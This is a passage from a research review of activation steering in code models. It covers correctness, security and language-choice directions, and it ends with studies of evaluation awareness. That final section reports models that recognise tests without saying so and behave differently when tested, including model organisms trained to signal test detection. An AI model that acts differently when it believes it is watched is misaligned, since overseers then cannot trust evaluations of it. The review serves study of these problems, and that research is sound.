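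In the same study, Pan and colleagues told 14 models to write no comments in their own code. Three models that normally begin with a block of comments lost the most, including Gemma-4-E4B, which fell by 14.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 6.1 points, and the other ten models showed no significant change. If switching on a comment concept makes a model write more comments, the effect on its code could depend on how much the model relies on those comments and whether they are correct.

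## Correctness and security of generated code

Whether a program is correct or secure depends on what it does when it runs, unlike whether it contains comments. Steering can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so the realistic hope is that switching on these two concepts makes the model use knowledge it already has.

In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng found that activating a correctness feature broke more programs than it fixed. In March 2026, Wendlinger and colleagues found that when they steered models towards security, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose in all six models, by between 0.9 and 7.5 percentage points.

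### Activating a feature for correct code

Tahimic and Cheng kept 40 percent of the MBPP problems for their final tests. Their reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 388 problems, of which Gemma-2-2B solved 116 (29.9 percent) without intervention.

Adding the feature for correct code at layer 16 fixed 4.04 percent of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones. In the test set, 11 programs were fixed and 17 broken, so the pass rate fell from 29.9 to 28.4 percent. The experiment doesn't show a reliable overall effect in either direction (exact McNemar test, p = 0.34). The tuning may be part of the reason the pass rate didn't improve, because it maximised the number of programs fixed and ignored the number broken.

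Tahimic and Cheng report that the repairs are statistically significant (p < 0.001). One of their comparisons is with the unaltered model, which writes the same program every time at temperature zero and so never repairs anything. Because that baseline is zero, almost any disturbance that repairs a handful of programs would look significant.

Some of the repairs are real improvements. One task was to write a function that counts how often each character occurs in a string. The unaltered model wrote `return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)`, which gives every character a count of zero. With the feature active, it wrote a loop that counts each character.

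The same feature at the same strength fixed 2.93 percent of failures (about 7 programs) in the chat version of the model, which solves 38.4 percent of the problems unaided. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the mechanism survives the training that turns a base model into a chat model, but they don't report how many programs the feature broke in the chat model.

### Removing the feature from the weights

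Tahimic and Cheng also edited the weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction. This made 83.6 percent of the previously correct solutions fail, compared with 19.0 percent for a control feature that didn't distinguish passing from failing code. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

The control makes this hard to judge, because it came from layer 1 and the tested feature from layer 16. Hidden states at layer 1 still mostly represent individual tokens, and later layers may hardly use the directions of features found there. A fairer control would be another layer 16 feature that is active just as often on code prompts. The steering experiment used the same control, so it has the same weakness.

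The damage also looks too broad to be about correctness. After the edit, the model wrote either nothing or only comments, which were often relevant to the task. The feature mainly raises the scores of formatting tokens such as spaces, tabs and comment signs. Python relies on indentation, so a model that can't write along this direction may be unable to lay out a program, even if it could otherwise solve the task.

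The control edit produced a surprise of its own. Removing the irrelevant feature fixed 5.5 percent of the failures, which is more than activating the feature for correct code did. The two interventions have nearly the same balance:

| Intervention | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the feature for correct code | 11 | 17 |
| Remove the irrelevant feature from the weights | 15 | 22 |

As with the random vectors in the type-prediction experiment, both interventions may simply be disturbing the model, which would fix some programs that were almost correct and break some that were barely correct.

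Tahimic and Cheng also measured the model's attention at the end of the prompt. Activating the feature for correct code increased the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and activating the feature for failing code reduced it by 12.7. They infer that successful generation depends more on the tests than on the problem description, and advise developers to include test examples in their prompts. This is weak evidence for the advice, though the advice may still be sound. Activating the correct-code feature lowered the pass rate even though it increased attention to the tests, and the failing-code feature was activated so strongly that the model repeated a single digit. Comparing attention in successes and failures without activating either feature would be a more direct test.

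### Whether the model detects its own errors

Tahimic and Cheng's most practical claim is that a different feature reliably predicts failures and could warn developers. They measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that really fail) and recall (the share of failing programs that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

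The error feature has a slightly lower F1 than a rule that flags every program as failing. The feature has a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821. Because 70.1 percent of the programs fail, the rule has a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The feature's scores imply that it flagged 381 of the 388 programs, and that 4 of the 7 it did not flag also failed.

The feature for predicting correct code has an F1 of only 0.504, which Tahimic and Cheng take as a sign that models represent errors but not correctness. Yet always answering "correct" gives 0.460, so this feature does beat its trivial rival. It even makes the better alarm if developers review the programs it doesn't mark as correct:

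| What gets flagged | Programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that fail | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 388 | 70% | 100% |
| Programs the error feature marks | 381 | 70% | 99% |
| Programs the correctness feature doesn't mark | 123 | 84% | 38% |

Neither feature is a strong predictor, as their AUROC of about 0.6 suggests. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate or the threshold. More programs fail at high temperatures, and once 97 percent fail, flagging every program gives an F1 of 0.986. The error feature's F1 rose to the same value at high temperatures. Tahimic and Cheng interpret this as robustness, but the higher failure rate could explain it. In the chat model, the feature's F1 is 0.772, and flagging every program gives 0.762.

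This undermines their proposal to steer only when the error feature predicts a failure. The feature flagged all but 3 of the 116 successes as failures, so selective steering could have prevented at most 3 of the 17 breakages. Steering only the 123 programs that the correctness feature does not flag would be more promising. If steering fixed and broke programs at the same rates as before, it would fix about four and break about three.

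Selective steering needs a better detector, which may be easier to build for specific security flaws. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each type of flaw. At each new token, their method adds a correction only for the flaws the probes detect, and the corrections weaken as the output grows. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the share of secure code by 8.9 percent and pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 2.1 percent. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) also describes a method that intervenes in a running model when the model uses internal representations that lead to vulnerable code.

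### When generated code counts as secure

Security is harder to score than correctness because a program can be secure without doing anything useful. Wendlinger and colleagues use the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which has 91 prompts covering 34 types of flaw in Python and C/C++. Unit tests check whether each program works. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, look for flaws in the program without running it, and the program counts as insecure if either finds one.

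Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one prompt:

| Attempts | Passes the tests | Analysers find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 3 (only comments) | no | no |

Pass@1, the share of programs that work, is 6 out of 10. Secure-pass@1, the share that both work and are secure, is 4 out of 10. Secure@1-pass, the share of working programs that are secure, is 4 out of 6.

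The security rate is the share of secure programs among those that compile, whether or not they pass the tests, after removing duplicates. Here the rate is 7 out of 10 if the three files of comments differ in wording. A model that wrote only comments, each worded differently, would have a perfect security rate and a secure-pass@1 of zero. Wendlinger and colleagues therefore recommend secure-pass as the main score.

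For several attempts, secure-pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs is both working and secure. If $s$ of $n$ sampled programs meet both conditions, it is

$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over prompts.

### Steering towards and away from secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues computed their direction from 50 pairs of Python snippets and used it for every programming language. They added it at one layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer. They chose the layer where adding the direction most often changed the model's choice between a secure and an insecure snippet. This was layer 12 or 13 in most models and layer 15 in StarCoder2.

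The effect can be easy to see in the code. One prompt was for code that stores a stock order in a database. When steered away from security, Llama 3.1 wrote code that put the user's text straight into the database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. It used placeholders, which prevent this, when steered towards security.

The table shows secure-pass@1 in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals over ten runs:

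| Model | Steered away from security | Unaltered | Steered towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.6 ± 0.8 | 33.0 ± 0.5 | 34.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.6 ± 0.6 | 49.7 ± 0.9 | 52.9 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral | 37.1 ± 0.8 | 44.2 ± 0.9 | 48.7 ± 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 ± 0.8 | 52.8 ± 1.0 | 60.3 ± 0.7 |
| CodeLlama | 42.9 ± 1.0 | 42.1 ± 1.1 | 48.2 ± 0.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 42.2 ± 0.9 | 45.5 ± 1.2 | 46.4 ± 1.5 |

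In DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, the positive and negative signs clearly move the score in opposite ways, as expected if the direction controls security. In Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, the score rises under both signs, although the rise under the negative sign is within the margin of error. The gain in StarCoder2 is also too small to distinguish from chance.

The intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same 91 prompts. The results could vary a good deal more across different prompts.

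In Llama 3.1, most of the gain came from correctness. Steering raised the share of programs that pass their tests from 75.9 to 78.8 percent, while the share of working programs that are secure went from 61.5 to 61.9 percent, well within the margin of error. In DeepSeek-Coder, both shares rose by four to five points. In CodeLlama, the share of working programs that are secure rose from 57.4 to 62.8 percent, but the share of programs that work fell slightly, from 68.1 to 65.7 percent.

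Stronger pushes make the picture in Llama 3.1 clearer. These percentages come from a separate set of runs:

| Strength | Passes the tests | Secure and passes | Security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73.1 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| −2 | 76.3 | 47.6 | 62.7 |
| −1 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 65.2 |
| 0 | 75.2 | 49.3 | 65.2 |
| 1 | 78.8 | 52.9 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 52.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 67.4 |

At −2 and −3, the secure-pass score falls, so the direction has some effect on security in this model too. At 3, the security rate is highest, but fewer programs work and the secure-pass score drops below the unaltered model's.

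Wendlinger and colleagues compared the security direction with five random vectors of equal length, but only in Llama 3.1. The random vectors gave a secure-pass score of 49.0 ± 1.2, about the same as no steering, so adding an arbitrary vector of this length doesn't explain the rise to 52.9 with the security direction. For the security of working programs, there was no clear difference between the random vectors (60.9 ± 1.6) and the security direction (61.9 ± 1.5). The same control in DeepSeek-Coder or Mistral, where the effects are larger, would have been more informative.

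### How general the security direction is

Wendlinger and colleagues also computed separate security directions for Python, C++ and Java, and a direction for correctness from Python programs into which they had inserted small bugs. These are the cosine similarities at layer 15:

| Model | Python and C++ | Python and Java | C++ and Java | Security and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
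| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The security directions are similar across languages, which supports using the Python direction for all of them. Java's is the least similar, perhaps because the two code samples in each Java pair differ in length by 159 characters on average, so the direction may partly reflect length.

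In the Llama models, the low overlap with correctness helps rule out the possibility that the direction just represents "I picked the better answer". All the pairs, including the correctness pairs, ask the model to choose between two snippets, so a direction with that meaning should appear in both sets and make the overlap high. The overlap is larger in DeepSeek-Coder, so this explanation is harder to dismiss there.

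Steering towards security can affect correctness even when the security and correctness directions overlap little. The two are almost perpendicular in Llama 3.1, the model in which steering towards security mostly made more programs work.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models represent different types of security fix quite differently in code that uses cryptography. The researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair differ in one decision, such as whether a key is random or fixed, or whether the hash function is SHA-256 or the weaker SHA-1. The changes in hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, for the same type of fix in different languages, but only 0.10 to 0.13 for different types of fix in the same language.

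Directions that are nearly perpendicular can still share enough to be useful. If ten vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{1.9/10} \approx 0.44$ with their average. Lu and colleagues scale every change to the same length, so that large changes don't dominate, and look for the axis that best fits all of them. They call the method CrypSteer. They also applied Wendlinger and colleagues' question format to their own pairs and compared the two directions at the same layer and strength. The table shows the percentage of programs that made the secure choice:

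| Model | Unaltered | Question format | CrypSteer | CrypSteer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 62.1 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 33.2 |
| CodeGemma | 46.3 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.2 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.2 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 50.8 |

CrypSteer has the expected effect with both positive and negative steering in all five models. This is stronger evidence for a shared security direction than the earlier study provides, at least for cryptography. When Lu and colleagues left out the type of fix they were testing, the gains were still 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 points with every type included.

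The question format worked well in Llama 3.1 but did almost nothing in DeepSeek-Coder, the reverse of what Wendlinger and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues note that tuning the layer and strength for each method might improve its results, so the contrast may reflect these settings or the narrower task. Either way, a model's response on one benchmark does not reliably predict its response on another.

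Their scores are also more lenient than secure-pass. They are based on whether a program parses or compiles and uses the required functions properly, not on whether it passes tests. CrypSteer raised the share of programs that were both secure and valid in this sense by 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points. At double the strength, that share fell in four of the five models.

### A written reminder instead of steering

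Developers who want secure code can also just ask for it. Wendlinger and colleagues tested this by adding a comment that stressed security to the start of the code. These are the results on CodeGuard+, in percent:

| Model | Condition | Passes the tests | Secure and passes | Security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Unaltered | 75.9 | 49.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Reminder | 66.6 | 46.2 | 70.7 |
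| Llama 3.1 | Steering | 78.8 | 52.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Both | 71.8 | 49.2 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 | Unaltered | 73.0 | 45.5 | 61.3 |
| StarCoder2 | Reminder | 19.6 | 13.7 | 81.7 |
| StarCoder2 | Steering | 72.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 |
| StarCoder2 | Both | 23.4 | 15.6 | 80.0 |

The reminder has the highest security rate of any method for both models. But Wendlinger and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often responded to the reminder with more comments and no code. On StarCoder2's input-validation tasks, an average of 8.5 out of 10 outputs were duplicates, and only 0.25 worked. The comparison may understate how well reminders work in general, because these models were completing a file, and a model is more likely to write a comment when the file opens with one.

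The reminder does better when the model gets several attempts. On CWEval, a second benchmark that runs the programs to check their security, the secure-pass scores were:

| Model | Unaltered, 1 attempt | Reminder, 1 attempt | Steering, 1 attempt | Unaltered, 10 attempts | Reminder, 10 attempts | Steering, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
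| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| CodeLlama | 19.0 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| Mistral | 17.0 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 35.8 | 46.3 | 39.0 |

Steering does best in every model with one attempt, but the reminder does clearly better in CodeLlama and Mistral with ten. The reminder seems to make many outputs useless while helping the model find a secure solution to more of the problems. A developer who can test every output automatically might therefore prefer the reminder, but one who wants a single suggestion while typing would be better off with steering.

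Constrained decoding, another alternative to a reminder, scored higher than steering for Llama 3.1 on CodeGuard+. It forces the output to include or avoid keywords that a developer has listed in advance. Its secure-pass score was 59.2, compared with 52.9 for steering, and using both gave 61.6. But someone has to write the keyword lists for each kind of task.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) compared steering in Llama 3.1 with more specific reminders, which list the pitfalls for one type of flaw. They steered with a separate security direction for each type of flaw. Because pushing towards security alone often made programs less correct, they added a second direction for correctness, computed from pairs in which both programs are secure but only one works. They applied each direction at the attention heads that mattered most for it, which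 they found by switching heads off one at a time and measuring how the model's preferences changed.

Each cell shows the percentage of programs with the flaw, followed by the percentage that a language model judged to be correct:

| Flaw | Unaltered | Written hints | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside a permitted folder | 32.9 / 72.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Scripts injected into web pages | 54.9 / 90.2 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
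| Execution of code supplied by a user | 51.0 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Unchecked security certificates | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 64.7 / 58.8 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

The hints made the code less correct for all five flaws, as the general reminder did in Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2. Steering made the code more correct for three of them. But the hints removed more of the flaws involving file access and user-supplied code than steering did.

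The table overstates the benefit of steering, because Yan and Yao chose the best settings for each flaw using the same 51 to 70 problems on which they report results. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still improved the balance of security and correctness for four of the five flaws, though only marginally for user-supplied code. The settings behind the striking result for stored objects were the same either way. Unit tests partly confirm that result, with the pass rate rising from 62.7 to 88.2 percent.

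That result is weaker when the model picks its tokens partly by chance. Yan and Yao summarise each condition by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share without the flaw. This product can differ from the share of programs that are both correct and free of the flaw, because the two properties may be related. For stored objects, steering raised the product from 20.8 to 94.1 percent when the model always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, the product with steering was only 39.6 percent, still about 30 points above the unaltered model.

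Written hints and steering also seem to work differently inside the model. For each type of flaw, Yan and Yao measured how the hints changed the output of the head that mattered most for security, using only prompts where the hints had prevented the flaw. The change was almost perpendicular to the security direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.02. They measured only one head per flaw, so the two methods could still overlap elsewhere. Combining hints with steering worked better than steering alone for file access and user-supplied code, the two flaws where steering alone had the least effect.

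## The choice of programming language

A parser, which checks a program's grammar, can usually tell whether code is Python or C++, so programming language is the concept whose effect is easiest to score. Researchers have changed a model's choice of language by amplifying one neuron, by strengthening a few attention heads, and by adding a direction to the hidden states. Most of them didn't run the resulting programs, so their results don't show whether the model still solved the task.

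### One neuron for C++

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, gave five models 84 scientific coding problems without naming a language, and ran each problem 25 times at a temperature of 1. C++ was rare in the outputs of all five models, although much scientific software uses it. The paper reports conflicting default languages for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one place it reports that Python makes up 70 to 80 percent of the model's outputs on nearly every task, and in another that Java makes up 76 percent.

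They looked for a single MLP neuron that favours C++. To find it, they passed each neuron's weights through the model's output layer, which turns a vector into a score for every token, and picked the neuron that most favoured the token "CPP". In Llama-3.2-3B, this neuron was in the last of the 28 layers. They then raised its activation by a fixed amount.

Amplifying a "C++" neuron raised the share of C++ from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent on many problems. Amplifying a "Python" neuron chosen the same way made the model choose Python almost every time. When the prompt allowed only these two languages, the model chose C++ about 73 percent of the time without amplification, and amplifying the C++ neuron raised this to between 80 and 100 percent on almost every problem.

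These shifts are large, but they may have little to do with a concept of C++. A last-layer neuron chosen for favouring "CPP" acts almost directly on the score of that word. In the two-language test, the language label at the start of the code block showed which language the model had chosen. Once a model has written the label `cpp`, it will probably continue in C++ without further intervention. Putting the label in the prompt would have been a useful comparison.

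The method was also brittle, because which neuron worked best, and how much to amplify it, depended on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Sharma and Raman did not validate the programs. The C++ program they print for solving a system of equations does not compile because it uses the variable `sum` outside the loop that declares it. It also never returns the solution. The unaltered model's Python program runs, but on its own example it returns values close to zero instead of the solution. The errors may therefore reflect a weak model more than the steering.

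They then tried a gradient-refined method that uses several steering vectors. For each training problem, they recorded the difference in the model's activity between a request for C++ and a request for Python. They clustered these differences and used each cluster's average as a steering vector. A probe at each layer picks the vector to add, and the refinement step trains the probes further while the model processes prompts.

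Refinement raised the probes' average accuracy from 40.5 to 55.6 percent in the 3B model and from 6.3 to 19.1 percent in Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model had only three clusters, so picking one at random would be right a third of the time. More importantly, these figures measure how often the probe picks the right cluster, not how often the model writes C++, so they can't show that the refined method steers better than the single neuron.

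### Attention heads that carry a language's name

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads whose output names the task. They passed each head's output through the model's output layer and checked whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens described the task. On questions about capital cities, some heads give "cities". On coding prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some give "Python" or "JavaScript", and one head in layer 9 gives either word, depending on the prompt.

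The experiment used 164 problems from HumanEval-X, a benchmark that poses the same problems in several languages. Each JavaScript prompt already contains the opening line of a JavaScript function, so switching to Python is harder than with a prompt that doesn't specify a language. In the paper's example, the model still writes JavaScript when the "Python" heads have a scaling factor of 1. At 6 it switches to Python, and at 10 it only repeats the word "Python". Across the problems, a moderate factor produced Python 90 percent of the time.

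In that example, however, every line of Python at factor 6 starts with two slashes, which makes it a JavaScript comment and leaves the JavaScript function empty. In the reverse example, which strengthens the "JavaScript" heads on a Python prompt, the JavaScript appears inside Python comments. In both cases, the model switches to the other language but still follows the grammar of the prompt's language by writing comments. Such a program would fail any test that expects a result. Yang and colleagues report no unit-test results, and it is unclear how many of the 90 percent look like this.

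### Adding a direction for a language or library

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with differences of means. They tested the choice between Python and C++, and between the libraries (collections of ready-made code) in four pairs, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.

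For Python and C++, they took 162 problems from an existing benchmark and removed the function signatures, which would have revealed the language. For each library pair, they had ChatGPT write 100 neutral prompts and 100 for each library. They used half the prompts to find the layer where steering produced the most outputs that used the target language or library, then tested that layer on the other half.

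Without steering, the models nearly always chose common options, such as Python and the numerical library NumPy. Steering shifted all three models towards the target. It often gave almost complete control over CodeGemma's choices, but its effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent. The models were harder to steer towards rare targets such as CuPy, a version of NumPy for graphics processors. The paper reports the success rates in charts and words.

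The vectors often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice, again mostly for common targets. A strong push may simply damage the model's use of the instruction, so that the model falls back on its default, which is usually the common option. Rahman and colleagues report no results for a random vector, which would have tested this explanation.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each output matched the target, though a parser could have distinguished Python from C++. Neither the judging nor the choice of layer depended on whether the programs worked. The researchers varied the steering strength for only one pair. Stronger steering produced more outputs that matched the target, but beyond a moderate strength the outputs became repetitive or incomplete.

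### Removing one language's neurons

Programming languages share loops, functions and many keywords, so suppressing one language inside a model may also disturb others. Two studies of language-specific neurons measured this by setting groups of neurons to zero, but none of the three steering studies did.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, removed neurons that are active mainly on one or two languages and measured how much worse the model then predicted existing code. They covered 11 programming languages and English. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons usually hurt predictions in that language most, but the gap was small for C# and Java. In CodeLlama 7B, removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt predictions in other languages more than in the intended one.

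Activity alone may be a poor guide to which neurons matter. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied the same selection method to Llama-3.1-8B and had the model write programs. Removing the supposed Python neurons lowered the Python score by 8 percent and the JavaScript score by 36 percent. They therefore also took into account how strongly the model's error depends on each neuron:

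$$\mathrm{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot |\nabla_{a_n(s)} \mathcal{L}(s)|\,\big]$$

Here $a_n(s)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on program $s$, $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's error in predicting that program, and $D_L$ is a set of programs in language $L$. A neuron counts as specific to a language if it ranks in the top 1 percent and its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

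The table shows pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts) on HumanEval-X, in percent, after removing the Python neurons or as many random ones:

| Model | Neurons removed | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 46.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,656 for Python | 7.9 | 9.2 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,656 random | 37.8 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
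| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | none | 76.8 | 98.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9,400 for Python | 43.9 | 97.0 | 60.8 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9,400 random | 54.9 | 82.3 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 51.8 |

In Llama, removing the Python neurons almost destroyed performance in JavaScript as well. In Qwen it hardly affected JavaScript, and removing random neurons did more damage to every other language except Java, where the damage was about equal. The overlap between languages therefore depends on the model, and it also depends on the pair of languages. In Llama, removing 315 Go neurons cut the Go score from 34.8 to 4.3 percent and left Java unchanged, while removing the C++ neurons lowered the Java score from 49.4 to 31.7 percent.

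These experiments show that a model needs certain neurons to write working Python. They don't show that those neurons make it choose Python, because a low pass@3 doesn't distinguish broken Python from a switch to another language.

Yin and colleagues compared hidden states for the same program written in different languages. The states were most similar in the middle of the network, at layers 8 to 15 in Llama and 31 to 43 in Qwen, where probes were also least accurate at recovering syntax. Steering these layers might change what a program does without changing its language, but the evidence that languages share them is only correlational.

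*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and return statements. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B used overlapping neurons for all seven pairs and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for six, but the overlap was 1.94 times as large in DeepSeek. Wilam removed neurons only in Qwen and only on Python code, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the shared neurons would harm performance on Rust. The layers with the clearest signal were 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, so a layer that works for steering in one model is a poor guess for another.

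### Changing the language and keeping the program

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested sharing by intervening on the model and running the resulting programs. Every prompt has a task description followed by the same ending. After the model processes the prompt, they block attention to the description, so the model must write the program from what it stored at the ending. They then edit those stored vectors, the keys and values that attention reads.

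Their hypothesis is that the stored state $Z$ is approximately a sum:

$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

where $f$ is what the program computes, $\lambda$ is the language and $s$ is the strategy, such as a loop or a function that calls itself. $Z_0$ is common to all tasks. If the hypothesis holds, the change from "add the digits" to "multiply the digits" is nearly the same vector in every language. The researchers can then estimate it from other languages and add it to a Rust prompt. They estimate the vector for a change of language in the same way, from other functions.

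The main models were Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV7-13.3B. The experiment used four tasks and ten languages. It never used Python as the language of the edited prompt, because every model defaults to Python and this would have inflated the scores. That left 36 trials for most conditions. A trial succeeded only if the program passed six unit tests and had the intended function, language or strategy.

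Vectors estimated from other contexts generally had most of the effect of vectors from the same context. Adding a function vector and a language vector to a prompt that specified neither also worked well, but controlling function, language and strategy together was much harder. Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect. The transfer between contexts is much stronger evidence of shared representations than similar hidden states or overlapping neurons, and it fits with the finding that type-prediction vectors carried over between Python and TypeScript.

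The conditions were favourable, though. The researchers chose tasks that the models could already solve with the description blocked, and they estimated each vector from prompts that described the task in the same words as the prompts that received it. The 36 trials are also far from independent, because they cover only four tasks.

A related experiment gives an idea of how much correctness suffers. The model was given an example program and had to write the same algorithm in the same language. Gemma-4-31B succeeded in 40 of 40 cases when it could reread the example and in 31 when blocked attention prevented this. When the researchers copied the stored vectors into a prompt without any example, it succeeded in 32. For Qwen3.6-27B, the counts were 40, 18 and 18. Blocking attention therefore caused nearly all the loss, and copying the vectors added none.

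Programming language and coding strategy are not fully separate. Christensen and colleagues took a vector for "use iteration" from Haskell alone and added it to a Java prompt. The model wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell and different from what it wrote when asked directly for iteration in Java. A parser would not detect this difference because it would classify both programs as Java.

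## Concepts about the model's situation

Some concepts, such as "this is a test" or "this attempt is about to fail", are about the model's situation rather than the code. A parser can't find them in a program, so researchers pick a behaviour that should depend on the concept and count how often it occurs when they strengthen or suppress that concept.

### Type hints as a sign of being tested

The tests AI developers run before releasing a model can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The usual check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from the UK AI Security Institute about two of Anthropic's models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised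 45.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up being tested in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints, the optional labels from the type-prediction experiment, during tests but not in deployment (ordinary use). The hints were a visible sign that the model recognized a test. Python normally ignores them when it runs a program, so they don't affect whether the code works. The model also treated any exchange with a fictional evaluation company as a test.

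Deleting the company's name from a prompt would change the text as well as the model's belief, just as deleting a comment does. The model could have learned to connect the name directly with type hints, without representing the exchange as a test. Hua and colleagues left the name in the prompt and steered the model towards deployment, which made the test behaviour less common. The name was the same in both runs, so the change must have come from the hidden states. This comparison is one row of the two-by-two design used for comments.

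In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models trained to use type hints in test-like contexts. They resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no remarks about being tested. Type hints were still more common in test-like contexts, by 7.0 percent in a Nemotron model and 65.3 percent in a smaller Qwen3.5 model, so the remarks weren't necessary for the behaviour.

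### A marker that works outside code

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a signal that would work on any kind of task, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classifies a prompt as a test.

They first trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models follow this rule. The model learned the rule, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. They then collected answers to benchmark questions that contained the sign and answers from real conversations that lacked it. They used another language model to remove the reasoning about tests and the sign, then trained the original model to prefer the edited versions. The sign appears more reliably when the system prompt identifies the model as one of the company's.

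To steer the model, they followed Hua and colleagues and used the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe deployment. They computed this direction in the original Qwen3.5-27B, which had never learned the rule, so it can't simply represent printing the sign. They added it at six layers, scaled at each to 10 percent of the hidden states' typical length to steer towards "test" and 12 percent to steer towards "deployment". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also scales its vectors to the average length of the hidden states, which makes steering strengths easier to compare across its six models.

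The table shows how often the model printed the sign, in percent:

| Prompts | No change | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered to "test" | Steered to "deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
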